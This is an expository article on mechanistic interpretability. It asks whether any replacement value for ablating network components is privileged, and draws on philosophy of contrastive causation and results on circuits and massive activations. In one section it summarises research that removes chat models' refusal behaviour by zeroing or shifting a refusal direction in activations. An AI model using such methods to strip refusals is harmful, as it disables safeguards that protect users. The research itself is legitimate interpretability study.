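# Is Any Counterfactual Baseline for Neural Network Interventions Privileged?

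## Why disabling part of a network requires a replacement value

In mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs, an ablation is an experiment on one part of a network. Researchers run the network on an input, replace the part's internal value with a different one, let the rest of the computation proceed, and measure how the output changes. If performance collapses, they usually conclude that the part mattered. The replacement value is called the baseline, and the size of the effect depends on it, sometimes heavily. Published studies use zeros, averages, values taken from other inputs, and constants fitted for the purpose. Li and Janson (2024) report no consensus on best practice in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*.

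Researchers disagree about whether any baseline is privileged, meaning that it alone measures what a component does. Several baselines have defenders. The rival view, contrast pluralism, is that a component has causal roles only relative to a contrast, the alternative that a causal claim compares with the actual state of affairs.

### What a transformer computes

Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the design behind current large language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities.

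In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced indirect-object identification, which became the field's most studied test case. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and the right continuation is "John", the person who is not the subject of the last clause. They generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and gave them to GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They scored it by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The average over more than 100,000 prompts was 3.56, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

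Inside the network, each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small) encoding the token and its position. Each layer then adds its output to this vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

A layer contains two kinds of block. Attention heads move information between tokens, so that the stream at the end of the prompt can pick up a name that occurred near the beginning. An MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each token's stream separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The individual numbers in the middle are the neurons. Both kinds of block take the stream as input and add their output back to it:

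stream after attention = stream + sum of the heads' outputs, each head computed from N(stream)

stream after MLP = stream after attention + MLP(N(stream after attention))

N is normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size before a block uses it. After the last layer, the network normalises the stream again, and a final matrix converts it into logits. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 blocks.

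Disabling part of a network also requires a baseline in other designs, because their later blocks still compute on what earlier blocks supply. The original transformer normalised after each addition, but *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes normalising before each read as the current standard. Some models, including OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, normalise each block's output as well as its input, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025). A few recent large models keep several parallel streams instead of one, and *GHC* (2026) builds on this design. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) cautions that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream.

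### Setting an activation by hand

A component is any part of a network that an experimenter can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP block, a neuron, or a direction in the residual stream. Its activation is the value it takes when the network runs on a given input. An intervention sets that activation to a value the experimenter chooses. In Li and Janson's procedure, the experimenter computes everything before the component as usual, replaces the component's output with the chosen value *a*, and then computes everything after it from the inputs it now receives, so that the change carries through to the network's output.

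The effect is the difference between two runs:

Δ = performance with the activation set to *a* − performance unmodified

A harmful ablation gives a negative Δ if performance is measured by logit difference, and a positive Δ if it is measured by loss, where higher is worse. Either way, Δ is defined only once someone chooses the replacement value *a*.

Disabling a component requires a replacement value because every later block computes a function of the residual stream and so needs an input. If we leave one head's term out of the sum, the stream still has 768 entries, and later blocks receive exactly what they would have received if the head had output a vector of zeros. Deletion is therefore a replacement with zero. Wang and colleagues make this point and call zero an arbitrary value, since later blocks may rely on a component's average output as a built-in offset. Oskin (2026) argues in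 *Through the Looking Glass* that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so an ablation has to write some value.

Each block normalises the residual stream before using it, so deleting a large term also changes the scale at which later blocks receive the other components' contributions.

Li and Janson consider retraining the network with components randomly switched off, so that it learns to treat zero as "no information". They point out that this changes the network, whereas the question was about the original one. Such training also encourages redundancy, which makes it harder to tell which component does what.

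### The candidates

Six baselines recur in what follows.

- Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero.
- Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a stated set of inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces it with its value on an input drawn at random from a stated distribution.
- Paired-prompt ablation, which papers often call counterfactual ablation, replaces it with its value on a prompt built to differ from the original in one chosen respect.
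- An uninformative baseline replaces it with a draw from a distribution that assumes as little as possible about the activation, such as a uniform distribution over a range.
- Optimal ablation replaces it with the constant that least disturbs the network's output on the task.

Resample and paired-prompt ablation both copy an activation from another run of the network, which is called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one component's activation with the saved one, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". A large shift indicates that the component handles the landmark. If the saved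 activation comes from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt instead, the same procedure tests for components that track the language of the text.

In discussing which replacement value to use, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) also lists activations from a run with random noise added to the input. Li and Janson put noise in a different class from zeros, means and random resamples, because a noisy version of an activation can still carry information about the input. By that test, paired-prompt ablation belongs with noise, because the paired prompt shares most of its words with the original.

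### Circuits and faithfulness

The choice of baseline matters more when researchers ablate many components at once, as they do when testing a circuit, a subset of components and connections said to carry out some behaviour. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. This amount, usually expressed as a share of the full network's performance, is the circuit's faithfulness.

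Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the indirect-object task. They left the MLP blocks intact and replaced the other activations outside the circuit with their averages over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These prompts keep the grammar but have no single right answer. Averages over ordinary task prompts would have preserved too many clues to the answer, such as the fact that one name occurs twice. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance.

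That 87% describes the circuit together with those averages. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, count the replacement value as one of six choices that define such a test. They compared the methods of seven published studies and found that no two made the same six choices. They conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the experimenters' decisions as well as the circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, note that the choice of replacement value can also affect which circuit is found, and they treat "circuit" as an operational term whose reference depends on the method of discovery.

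Oskin measured how much the choice of replacement value can affect results, using a network built to GPT-2 small's design. For each prediction, Oskin traced a circuit of components back from the output and ablated it. The prediction changed in a similar share of cases with each method: 81% with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values. Oskin then kept only the circuit and replaced all the other components. The prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values, so a researcher who used only zeros would have thought the circuit roughly ten times as self-sufficient as one who used only resampling. According to Oskin, much of what the network adds to the stream at a given position lowers the predicted token's logit. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes that effect, which can leave the logit higher than it was in the intact network.

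The choice of baseline does not always change the conclusion. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) zero-ablated circuits for six tasks in a range of newer models. They found that disabling one task's attention heads and MLP blocks harmed other tasks about as much as it harmed that task. They reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

### One component, two readouts

A simple example shows where the disagreements come from. Suppose a component's value *a* is 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half. A later part of the network, the readout, turns *a* into the output. We consider two possible readouts. The copy readout returns *a* unchanged, and the squared readout returns (*a* − 5)².

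One measure of the damage from an ablation is the mean squared change in the output, taken over inputs and any randomness in the replacement. This change is zero for the unmodified network, so the mean equals Δ.

| Baseline | Value written in | Δ, copy readout | Δ, squared readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 26 | 576 |
| Mean | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 4 or 6, at random | 2 | 0 |
| Paired prompt | the other value | 4 | 0 |
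| Uninformative | uniform on 0 to 10 | 9.33 | 109.33 |
| Best constant | 5 for copy; 4 or 6 for squared | 1 | 0 |

Under the copy readout, replacing the component with a constant *c* changes the output by *c* − 4 on half the inputs and *c* − 6 on the rest, so the mean squared change is (*c* − 5)² + 1. Setting *c* to 0 gives 26, of which 25 comes from the distance between zero and the component's usual range and 1 comes from losing the information about which value the component had. Setting *c* to 5 gives the minimum, 1. Li and Janson prove more generally that the mean is the best constant when the output depends linearly on the component and the loss is squared error.

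Even here, resampling produces a larger average squared change than using the mean. Half the time the random draw matches the original and nothing changes. The other half it is off by 2, for a squared change of 4, so the average is 2. *The Hydra Effect* explains that, in general, mean ablation uses the average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many separate replacements.

With the squared readout, the output is always 1 in ordinary operation, because 4 and 6 are both at distance 1 from 5. Replacing the component's value with zero raises the output to 25, a change of 24, or 576 when squared. Replacing it with the mean lowers the output to 0, a change of 1. Resampling and swapping leave the output at 1, because each only exchanges one ordinary value for another. The mean is no longer the best constant, because the component never takes the value 5, and the readout gives 0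 there instead of 1.

The replacement value affects which readout appears to depend more on the component. With zeros, the squared readout appears more dependent by a factor of 22, and with the uninformative baseline by a factor of about 12. With means, the two come out equal. A researcher who resamples, swaps or fits the best constant would conclude that the copy readout uses the component and the squared readout does not use it at all. That conclusion is right in one sense, since an engineer could hard-wire the component to 4 without changing any output of the squared readout. But the 576 is not a mistake either, because if the component's output fell to zero, through a fault or an edit to the network, the squared readout's output would jump from 1 to 25.

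## What would make a baseline privileged

In the toy example, the squared readout depends on its component if the alternative to 4 is 0, but not if the alternative is 6. Philosophers found the same pattern in everyday causal claims before researchers began ablating transformers. Their analysis can be used to say what a privileged baseline would be.

### Causal claims with a "rather than"

In *Causal Contextualism*, Schaffer describes a railway switch with three settings. "Local" sends a train slowly to the station, "express" sends it there quickly, and "broken" sends it to disaster. Someone sets the switch to "local", and the passengers arrive. Whether the setting caused them to arrive depends on the alternative it is compared with, even though the switch, track and train are the same. It did if the alternative is "broken", because the train would have been wrecked, but not if the alternative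 is "express", because they would have arrived anyway.

Schaffer concludes that a causal claim relates four things:

c rather than c* causes e rather than e*

Here c and e are the actual cause and effect, and c* and e* are their alternatives. Roughly, the claim is true if e* would have happened had c* happened. So the local setting rather than the express one caused the passengers to arrive slowly rather than quickly.

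Hitchcock's *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims* (1996) had already treated ordinary causal claims as contrastive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003), Hitchcock's work inspired a form that includes an alternative only to the cause, and Schaffer defended the four-part form, which also includes an alternative to the effect, in 2005. The encyclopedia's reason for including both is that effects go on to cause other things. If one domino's falling rather than standing makes a second fall rather than stand, the second domino's contrast is needed again to describe its effect on a third. A layered network is a chain of this kind, since a change in one block's output changes what the next block computes.

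In the interventionist theory from James Woodward's 2003 book, a cause is something one could manipulate to change the effect. Raatikainen (2010), in *Causation, Exclusion, and the Special Sciences*, explains that the theory is contrastive because it relates variables that each have at least two possible values. A causal claim has the form "X's being x1 rather than x2 causes Y's being y1 rather than y2." Choosing a different x2 gives a different claim, which may be false even if the original is true. Unless there is a reason to choose otherwise, the default is to compare the presence of the cause with its absence. This is little help with an activation, because no activation value in a transformer simply means "absent".

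An ablation fits the four-part form closely. The activation on the current input is c, the baseline is c*, the normal output is e, and the output after the replacement is e*. The ablation sets the activation to c*, so the experimenter can observe e* instead of guessing it. For the squared readout, 4 is the local setting, 6 is express and 0 is broken. The output is 1 rather than 25 because the component is 4 rather than 0, but whether the component is 4 or 6 makes no difference to the output.

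The performance measure narrows down e*. For example, if the measure is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names, ablating a head that only raises both logits equally leaves the score unchanged.

Some baselines are distributions rather than single values. Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, allows for this by replacing c* and e* with sets of alternatives, C* and E*. On this account, a causal claim is well defined only if either all members of C* are suitably related to members of E* or none are. The uninformative baseline violates this condition for the squared readout. Suppose the component's actual value is 4, so that the output is 1. Among the other values between 0 and 10, only 6 leaves the output at 1. There is therefore no definite answer to whether the component's being 4, rather than anything else in the range, caused the output to be 1. The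 experiment still produces a number, 109.33, but it is an average over contrasts in which the output changes and one in which it does not.

A defender of a privileged baseline can accept the four-part form and still hold that one choice of c* is right. They do not have to deny, as some philosophers do, that causal claims need contrasts.

### Three kinds of privilege

A baseline could be "the right one" in several senses. The strongest is universal privilege, which means that one baseline is right for every question about what a component does. The toy example is a problem for this claim, because an engineer planning to hard-wire the squared readout's component needs a different baseline from an engineer guarding against a fault. A defender of universal privilege has to show that at least one of these engineers is not asking what the component does.

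Relative privilege is a weaker claim, that one baseline is correct once the question has been fixed. Li and Janson defend optimal ablation this way. They first ask what the best performance is that the model could have achieved on the task without the component, and they call optimal ablation canonical "in a certain sense" relative to that question. They then prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input does less damage than the best constant. Someone with a different question can accept the proof and still use another baseline.

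*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, takes a similar position on zero ablation. It splits a head's output into an average and a deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. The study uses zeros to test how sensitive a model is to removing a head completely, and expressly does not claim that zero ablation is the only correct method.

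Contrast pluralists can accept relative privilege, since they agree that a stated contrast has a right baseline. But when a question is too vague to pick out one baseline, none is privileged even relative to that question. For example, a researcher who asks whether an attention head carries information about the landmark in "The Colosseum is in" has not yet decided whether to replace the Colosseum with the Louvre, the Kremlin or a bus stop.

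The third kind of privilege is dominance. One baseline dominates another if it works better for every question anyone would ask. Unqualified advice to use means instead of zeros is a dominance claim, and it could be true even if the mean were not the right baseline for any question. Dominance may also leave no single best baseline. If resampling and paired prompts both dominated zeros, but each worked better than the other for some questions, researchers could stop using zeros but would still have to choose between the other two.

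### Five tests

Arguments for a particular baseline usually appeal to one or more of five requirements.

Input independence requires that the replacement contain no information about the input. This is desirable because a replacement that preserves some of the component's information makes the component look less important than it is. Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input, and partial otherwise. Of the six baselines, only the paired prompt is partial. In the toy example it hides nothing, because one can infer from a replacement value of 6 that the original value was 4.

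Recoding invariance requires that an ablation's result not depend on how we write the network down. Two programs can compute the same function with the same parts but store one part's output in different units. If an ablation gives different results for the two, some of the result comes from the choice of units.

Reachability requires that the replacement put the network in a state that a real input could produce. Training shapes a network's behaviour only on the states that occur during training, so its reaction to other states may reveal little about how it normally works. How much this matters in practice is an empirical question. In the toy example, 4 and 6 meet this requirement, while 0 and 5 do not.

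A fourth requirement is that the method leave the experimenter no free choice. Two laboratories would then get the same number, and neither could choose a baseline to get the result it wanted. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the performance measure and the reference distribution among the choices that affect results and that researchers often leave implicit. Zero meets this requirement best, because nobody has to choose a set of inputs to average over or sample from. But a rule that leaves no choice can still be arbitrary, and Li and Subramani see no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component.

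The last requirement is that the baseline be relevant to the question someone asked, since a precise answer to a different question is no use. This requirement does not make the results subjective, as Raatikainen (2006) explains in *Mental Causation, Interventions, and Contrasts*. People's interests determine which contrast they choose, but once they have chosen it, the causal claim is objectively true or false.

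### When removing information gives the wrong answer

Input independence and relevance can conflict. Suppose that one head's activation on the Colosseum prompt encodes both the landmark and the language of the text. The researcher has a collection of such prompts, some in English and some in Italian, and wants to know whether the head's information about the landmark produces "Rome".

No baseline passes both tests for this question. The experiment should change the landmark and leave the language alone, so the replacement has to match the prompt's language, English or Italian. It therefore carries information about the input and fails the test of input independence. A replacement that passes that test, such as the head's average over the whole collection, disturbs the language along with the landmark, and the researcher cannot tell which change affected the output.

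Li and Janson acknowledge that, because paired prompts share most of their words, the copied activation is less likely to contradict what the rest of the network has computed. They suggest that, where researchers can construct good pairs, this may be the best of the earlier methods at isolating the loss of information. They object that the copied activation leaves some information in place, and that designing the pairs is subjective work that researchers must redo for every task. For some tasks, especially broad ones, suitable pairs may not exist.

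The first objection is sound if the question is about everything the component contributes. It is much weaker if the question is only about the landmark, because the experiment was then supposed to hold the remaining information fixed. Input independence is therefore better understood as a consequence of asking the first question than as a requirement on every ablation. The objection about subjective design remains in either case, since someone still has to decide what counts as changing only the landmark.

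### The recoding test on the toy example

We first rewrite the network with the copy readout so that the component subtracts 5 from its output and the readout adds 5 back. The component's values become −1 and 1, and the network's output is unchanged on every input. Zero ablation still sets the component to 0, but the readout now turns this into 5, which is 1 away from both normal outputs, so the damage falls from 26 to 1.

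In a second rewriting, the component stores the cube of its value, 64 or 216, and the readout takes the cube root. The uninformative baseline's range changes with the units in both rewritings, becoming −5 to 5 for the shift and 0 to 1000 for the cube.

| Baseline | Δ, original | Δ, after subtracting 5 | Δ, after cubing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 26 | 1 | 26 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1.04 |
| Resample | 2 | 2 | 2 |
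| Paired prompt | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Uninformative | 9.33 | 9.33 | 11 |
| Best constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cubing leaves the zero baseline unchanged only because the cube of zero is zero. The mean of 64 and 216 is 140, whose cube root is about 5.19 instead of 5, so the damage becomes (5.19 − 5)² + 1, or 1.04. The damage increases more for the uniform baseline because cube roots bunch towards the top of the range. Half of all draws between 0 and 1000 are above 500, and the cube root of 500 is 7.9. The average squared distance from 5 rises from 8.33 to 10, and the total damage rises from 9.33 to 11.

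*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows algebraically why a constant shift in a component's value changes the effect of zeroing the component but not the effect of swapping in its value from another input. Let α(x) be the component's value on input x, and β the weight with which it affects the output. Swapping the value from input A into a run on input B changes the output by β(α(A) − α(B)). Zeroing the component changes it by −βα(B). A constant added to α cancels out of the first expression but remains in the second.

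Resampling and swapping pass both versions of the test because they insert values that the component itself produced, and the readout converts those values back correctly whatever units the component uses. The best constant passes because the search covers every possible value and recoding only relabels them. After cubing, for example, the best value is 125, which the readout turns back into 5. In practice, this depends on finding the true optimum. Li and Janson search by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean, and in different units that search could end at a constant that isn't equivalent.

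The test has a precedent in work on saliency methods, which score how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) added a constant to the inputs in a way that made no difference to the model, but several methods still attributed some of the output to the constant. Methods that measure from a reference point passed or failed depending on the reference and the kind of transformation.

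### Whether the cube is a fair test

The shift has a direct counterpart in real transformers. In GPT-2, each attention head adds a fixed offset to the values it collects from other tokens. The head's attention weights sum to 1, so this offset contributes the same constant vector to the head's output on every input. The attention block also has a fixed offset, which is added to the combined output of its heads. A programmer can move the constant vector from the head to the block's offset without changing anything the network computes. Zero-ablating the head removes this vector only if it hasn't been moved to the block.

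The cube has no such counterpart for a head's output. Later blocks receive the sum of everything in the residual stream, and the cube root of a sum is not the sum of the cube roots. If a single head wrote its output in cubed form, a later block would have to separate that head's contribution from the others before undoing the cube. So the mean's small failure on the cube does not count against it for components that write to the stream. Averaging is unaffected by shifts or by a change of axes for the whole stream.

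However, nonlinear recodings do occur inside an attention head. A head computes a score for each token it can attend to, then converts the scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The scores can be recovered from the weights, up to an added constant that doesn't affect the weights. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on one input and 0.9 and 0.1 on another. Averaging the weights gives 0.7 and 0.3, while averaging the scores and then converting them gives 0.75 and 0.25. Both are mean ablations of the same attention pattern, so a researcher who reports one has to specify whether the scores or the weights were averaged.

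## Zero as the baseline

In 2019, Michel, Levy and Neubig introduced the method of zeroing attention heads, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). They zeroed the 144 heads of BERT, an early Google language model, one at a time and found that most contributed little. Many recent studies still use zeros.

### The case for zero

Because heads and MLP blocks only add to the residual stream, zeroing one is equivalent to deleting its weights. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses this equivalence to shrink networks. In GPT-2 small, deleting a head removes about 197,000 weights, and deleting an MLP block removes about 4.7 million. An engineer can also delete a mean-ablated component, but has to put a constant vector in its place.

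A zero baseline needs no dataset, so two laboratories that zero the same head can differ only in their test prompts and performance measure. Zeroing a part also shows what this network would do if that part were removed, which people want to know.

Even zeroing a head is easy to get wrong. In each layer, a single matrix mixes the outputs of all the heads, so zeroing a head-sized slice after this step removes a little of every head's output instead of one head's entire output. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and compared it with the correct method on a task where GPT-2 small repeats a sequence of four words. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

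Zero ablation correctly describes pruning when an engineer removes a component and does nothing else, but that is rarely the best way to prune. García-Carrasco and colleagues worked backwards from the last layer of GPT-2 small, ablating each component in turn and deleting it if the model's predictions barely changed. The task was to complete acronyms, for example by predicting the last letter of "CEO". They could remove about 20% of the weights (not counting the token embeddings) before accuracy collapsed when they replaced components with zeros. When they used mean activations instead, they removed 33% and kept 100% accuracy, although only two attention heads remained. Replacing a component with its mean requires storing only 768 numbers.

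### What goes wrong when the average disappears

A component's average output is present throughout training, so the weights of later layers come to depend on it.

Suppose a later neuron fires when the sum of its inputs exceeds 5. One head contributes between 3 and 5, with an average of 4, and the other components together contribute between 0 and 2. In the intact network the sum ranges from 3 to 7, so the neuron fires on some inputs and not on others. If we fix the head at 4, the neuron still fires whenever the other components contribute more than 1. If we fix the head at 0, the sum never exceeds 2 and the neuron never fires. Zeroing the head therefore also stops the neuron from responding to the other components, and the experimenter will attribute the whole loss to the head.

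Real networks seem to contain such arrangements. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) traces the gate thresholds in MLP blocks to a reference direction that the residual stream carries.

Removing a large average also changes the scale of everything else. Many current models normalise the stream with this formula:

N(h) = √d × h / ‖h‖

Normalisation multiplies the residual stream vector h by √d/‖h‖, where d is the number of entries in h and ‖h‖ is its length. Suppose one head's output has length 4, the sum of all the other contributions has length 3, and the two are at right angles. Then h has length 5, and normalisation multiplies the other contributions by √d/5. Setting the head's output to zero reduces the length to 3 and raises the factor to √d/3, so the next block receives every other component's contribution 67% larger than before. If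 the head's output is mostly constant across inputs, replacing it with its mean leaves the scale roughly unchanged.

Finally, as Huang points out, a head's output is never exactly zero during training. The output is a weighted average of vectors from other tokens, and these would have to cancel perfectly. A head's mean output is usually a value that no input produces either, so this argument against zero is incomplete. But the mean lies in the middle of the head's usual outputs, while zero can lie far outside them, and zero often does much more damage as a result. Li and Janson found that, for the median component on the indirect-object task, the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero.

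### Massive activations

The most extreme evidence against zero comes from a few very large activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the largest entry in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, was about 2,600, while the median size was 0.2. A text produces at most four of these massive activations. They always occupy the same two dimensions of the stream vector and occur only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They also vary little across texts. The largest averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141.

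Sun and colleagues replaced these few numbers with zeros or with their averages at the layer where they first appear, then ran the rest of the network. They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as uncertain as it is about the next token, so lower is better. On text from Wikipedia, LLaMA2-7B had a perplexity of 5.47. Zeros made it infinite, while averages left it at 5.47. In the larger LLaMA2-13B, zeros raised it from 4.88 to 5,729, and averages again made no difference. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. They concluded that massive activations work as fixed biases, constants that the network needs but that contain almost no information about the text.

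The normalisation formula helps explain how so few numbers can matter so much. LLaMA2-7B's stream has 4,096 entries. At the first token, two of them, about 2,557 and −1,507, give the vector a length of about 2,970, so the next block's normalisation shrinks an ordinary entry of 0.2 to 0.004. If we zero the two large entries and all the others have size 0.2, the length falls to about 13 and the same ordinary entry becomes 1 after normalisation, roughly 230 times larger.

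Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more models. These are some of their perplexities on the Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unmodified | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
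| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Replacing these activations with their averages did almost no harm in any model, so the finding that they are nearly constant holds up well. The effect of replacing them with zeros ranged from negligible to catastrophic, even between two sizes of Gemma 2. Owen and colleagues looked for a property that would predict which models break and found no clear one.

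A model that assigned equal probability to all 32,768 tokens in Mistral's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 32,768. The zeroed Mistral model's perplexity was 26 million because it gave high probabilities to wrong tokens. Loss of information alone cannot explain this. Much of the damage must come from what Li and Janson call spoofing, in which the replacement value gives later layers wrong information.

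According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), heads direct much of their attention to the tokens with massive activations. They collect nearly the same values from those tokens on every input, which adds a fixed offset to their outputs. When Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with an explicit offset, massive activations did not develop, but Owen and colleagues report that this does not prevent them in some other models. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) suppressed massive activations by changing how the network normalises its stream, without making the trained models worse at predicting text. Transformers in general can therefore do without massive activations, but a network that has learned to store a constant in them may fail when someone deletes it.

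### Zero along a direction

When the component is a direction in the residual stream, its activation is the stream's coordinate along that direction. To remove a concept from a model, researchers often set this coordinate to zero, a method called directional ablation. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue that zero is the wrong target. Most behaviours in a network have a typical level other than "none", and typical activations are often far from the origin.

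Their example is refusal, the tendency of chat models to turn down harmful requests. They average the activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and take the difference between the two averages as the refusal direction. For an activation v, the two methods are:

directional ablation: v′ = v − p(v)

affine version: v′ = v − p(v) + p(m)

Here p(·) is the part of a vector that lies along the refusal direction, and m is the average activation on harmless requests. The second method moves the coordinate along that direction to its average on harmless requests. "Affine" means linear plus a constant, and directional ablation leaves out the constant, so it sets the coordinate to 0. If the coordinate averages 7 on harmless requests and 12 on harmful ones, 0 is further from the harmless average than 12 is.

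Whether this matters in practice depends on the model. Earlier researchers had stopped several models from refusing by setting the coordinate to zero. When Marshall and colleagues tried this on Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a non-transformer language model, the output was nonsense, but the affine version produced coherent text. They tested the affine method on ten open models in all and found that it controlled refusal more precisely than adding a fixed multiple of the direction.

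Marshall and colleagues chose the constant in their method by treating not refusing as the neutral state. They say the same analysis could treat refusal as neutral instead. The target would then be 12. They have therefore replaced the origin with the average harmless request, which is a stated contrast rather than a point that is neutral for every purpose.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of directions spanning up to five dimensions that all controlled refusal in every model tested, so refusal does not depend on a single direction. Someone who wants to remove refusal may therefore have to choose a neutral value for each of several coordinates.

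### One head and one feature in Gemma

An experiment from May 2026 shows that the choice between zero and the mean can reverse a conclusion about an attention head. A researcher trained a sparse dictionary on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The dictionary rewrites the residual stream at each token as a sum of 100 learned vectors, called features, chosen from 16,384. One feature was active at the second occurrence of a recently repeated word. To find which head in the layer drove this feature, the researcher tested the heads on 2,000 prompts in which a word recurs.

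| Head ablated | Change in feature, zeros | Change in feature, means |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 looks like the source of the feature under zero ablation, but no head in the layer does under mean ablation. This qualitative result held for dictionaries trained from three random seeds, though the percentages come from one run on one layer of one model. The two methods agreed on a different feature, which responds to parallel phrasing and fell by about 30% under both when the researcher ablated head 6.

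The researcher argued that zero was at fault because the network had never encountered it and reacted unpredictably. The average could also explain the results, since every test prompt contained a repetition and the researcher averaged the head's output over those same prompts. If head 3 signals "this word has occurred before" on all of them, some of that signal survives in the average and can keep the feature active. Both results could then be right, because the feature would need some output from head 3, but its output for a typical repetition would be enough. Averaging over prompts without repetitions would help distinguish the two explanations, but the researcher did not report such a test.

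Huang's later results on GPT-2 small are a further reason for caution about zeroing heads on repetition tasks. On new examples, zeroing one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. But the evidence that these heads were specific to copying was weak (p = 0.078) and became weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Huang could not rule out that part of the effect was general disruption.

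In other cases, zeros and means give similar results, as they did across Li and Subramani's six tasks. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means. *Beyond Importance* (2026) tested factual recall in GPT-2 small and found that the first layer's MLP block was the most important component under zeros, means and swapped activations. Zeros and means should give similar results when a component's average output is small, or when its variation matters much more than its average. Running both shows whether the average makes a difference.

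### Where zero is an ordinary value

The objections to zero are much weaker when a component often outputs zero anyway. The simplest example is a ReLU neuron, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a neuron outputs exactly zero on many inputs, so training has adapted later layers to that value. Zeroing the neuron compares firing with not firing, the contrast between presence and absence that interventionists treat as the default.

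GPT-2 small uses a smoother function called GELU. Its output is close to zero for strongly negative inputs but dips to about −0.17 for mildly negative ones. In many newer models, each neuron multiplies a gate by a second signal, and the product is close to zero when the gate is nearly closed. For these neurons, zero is only approximately the off state.

The case for zero is stronger for features in a sparse dictionary. If a dictionary uses 100 of its 16,384 features per token, the average feature is zero on 99.4% of tokens. Such dictionaries usually also store a separate constant vector, so zeroing a feature leaves the stream's overall offset in place. But zero is an unusual value for a feature that is active on nearly every token, so zeroing it raises the same problems as zeroing a head.

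In these cases, the off state is special, not the number zero. Suppose a programmer adds 5 to a ReLU neuron's output and has later layers subtract 5. To represent "not firing", an intervention must now set the output to 5. A baseline therefore passes the recoding test if it is defined as the off value, but not if it is defined as the number zero.

Attention heads cannot turn off in the same way, because their attention weights always sum to 1. When a head is idle on an input, it typically directs most of its attention to the first token. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes earlier work according to which the first token absorbs this attention without adding anything to the head's output. If that is right, a head's idle output is close to zero, and zero ablation amounts to making the head idle. But if the first token supplies a constant offset, as described in the survey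 on attention sinks, then the head's idle output is that offset. An experimenter can measure it on inputs where nearly all the head's attention goes to the first token, and use it as the baseline instead of zero.

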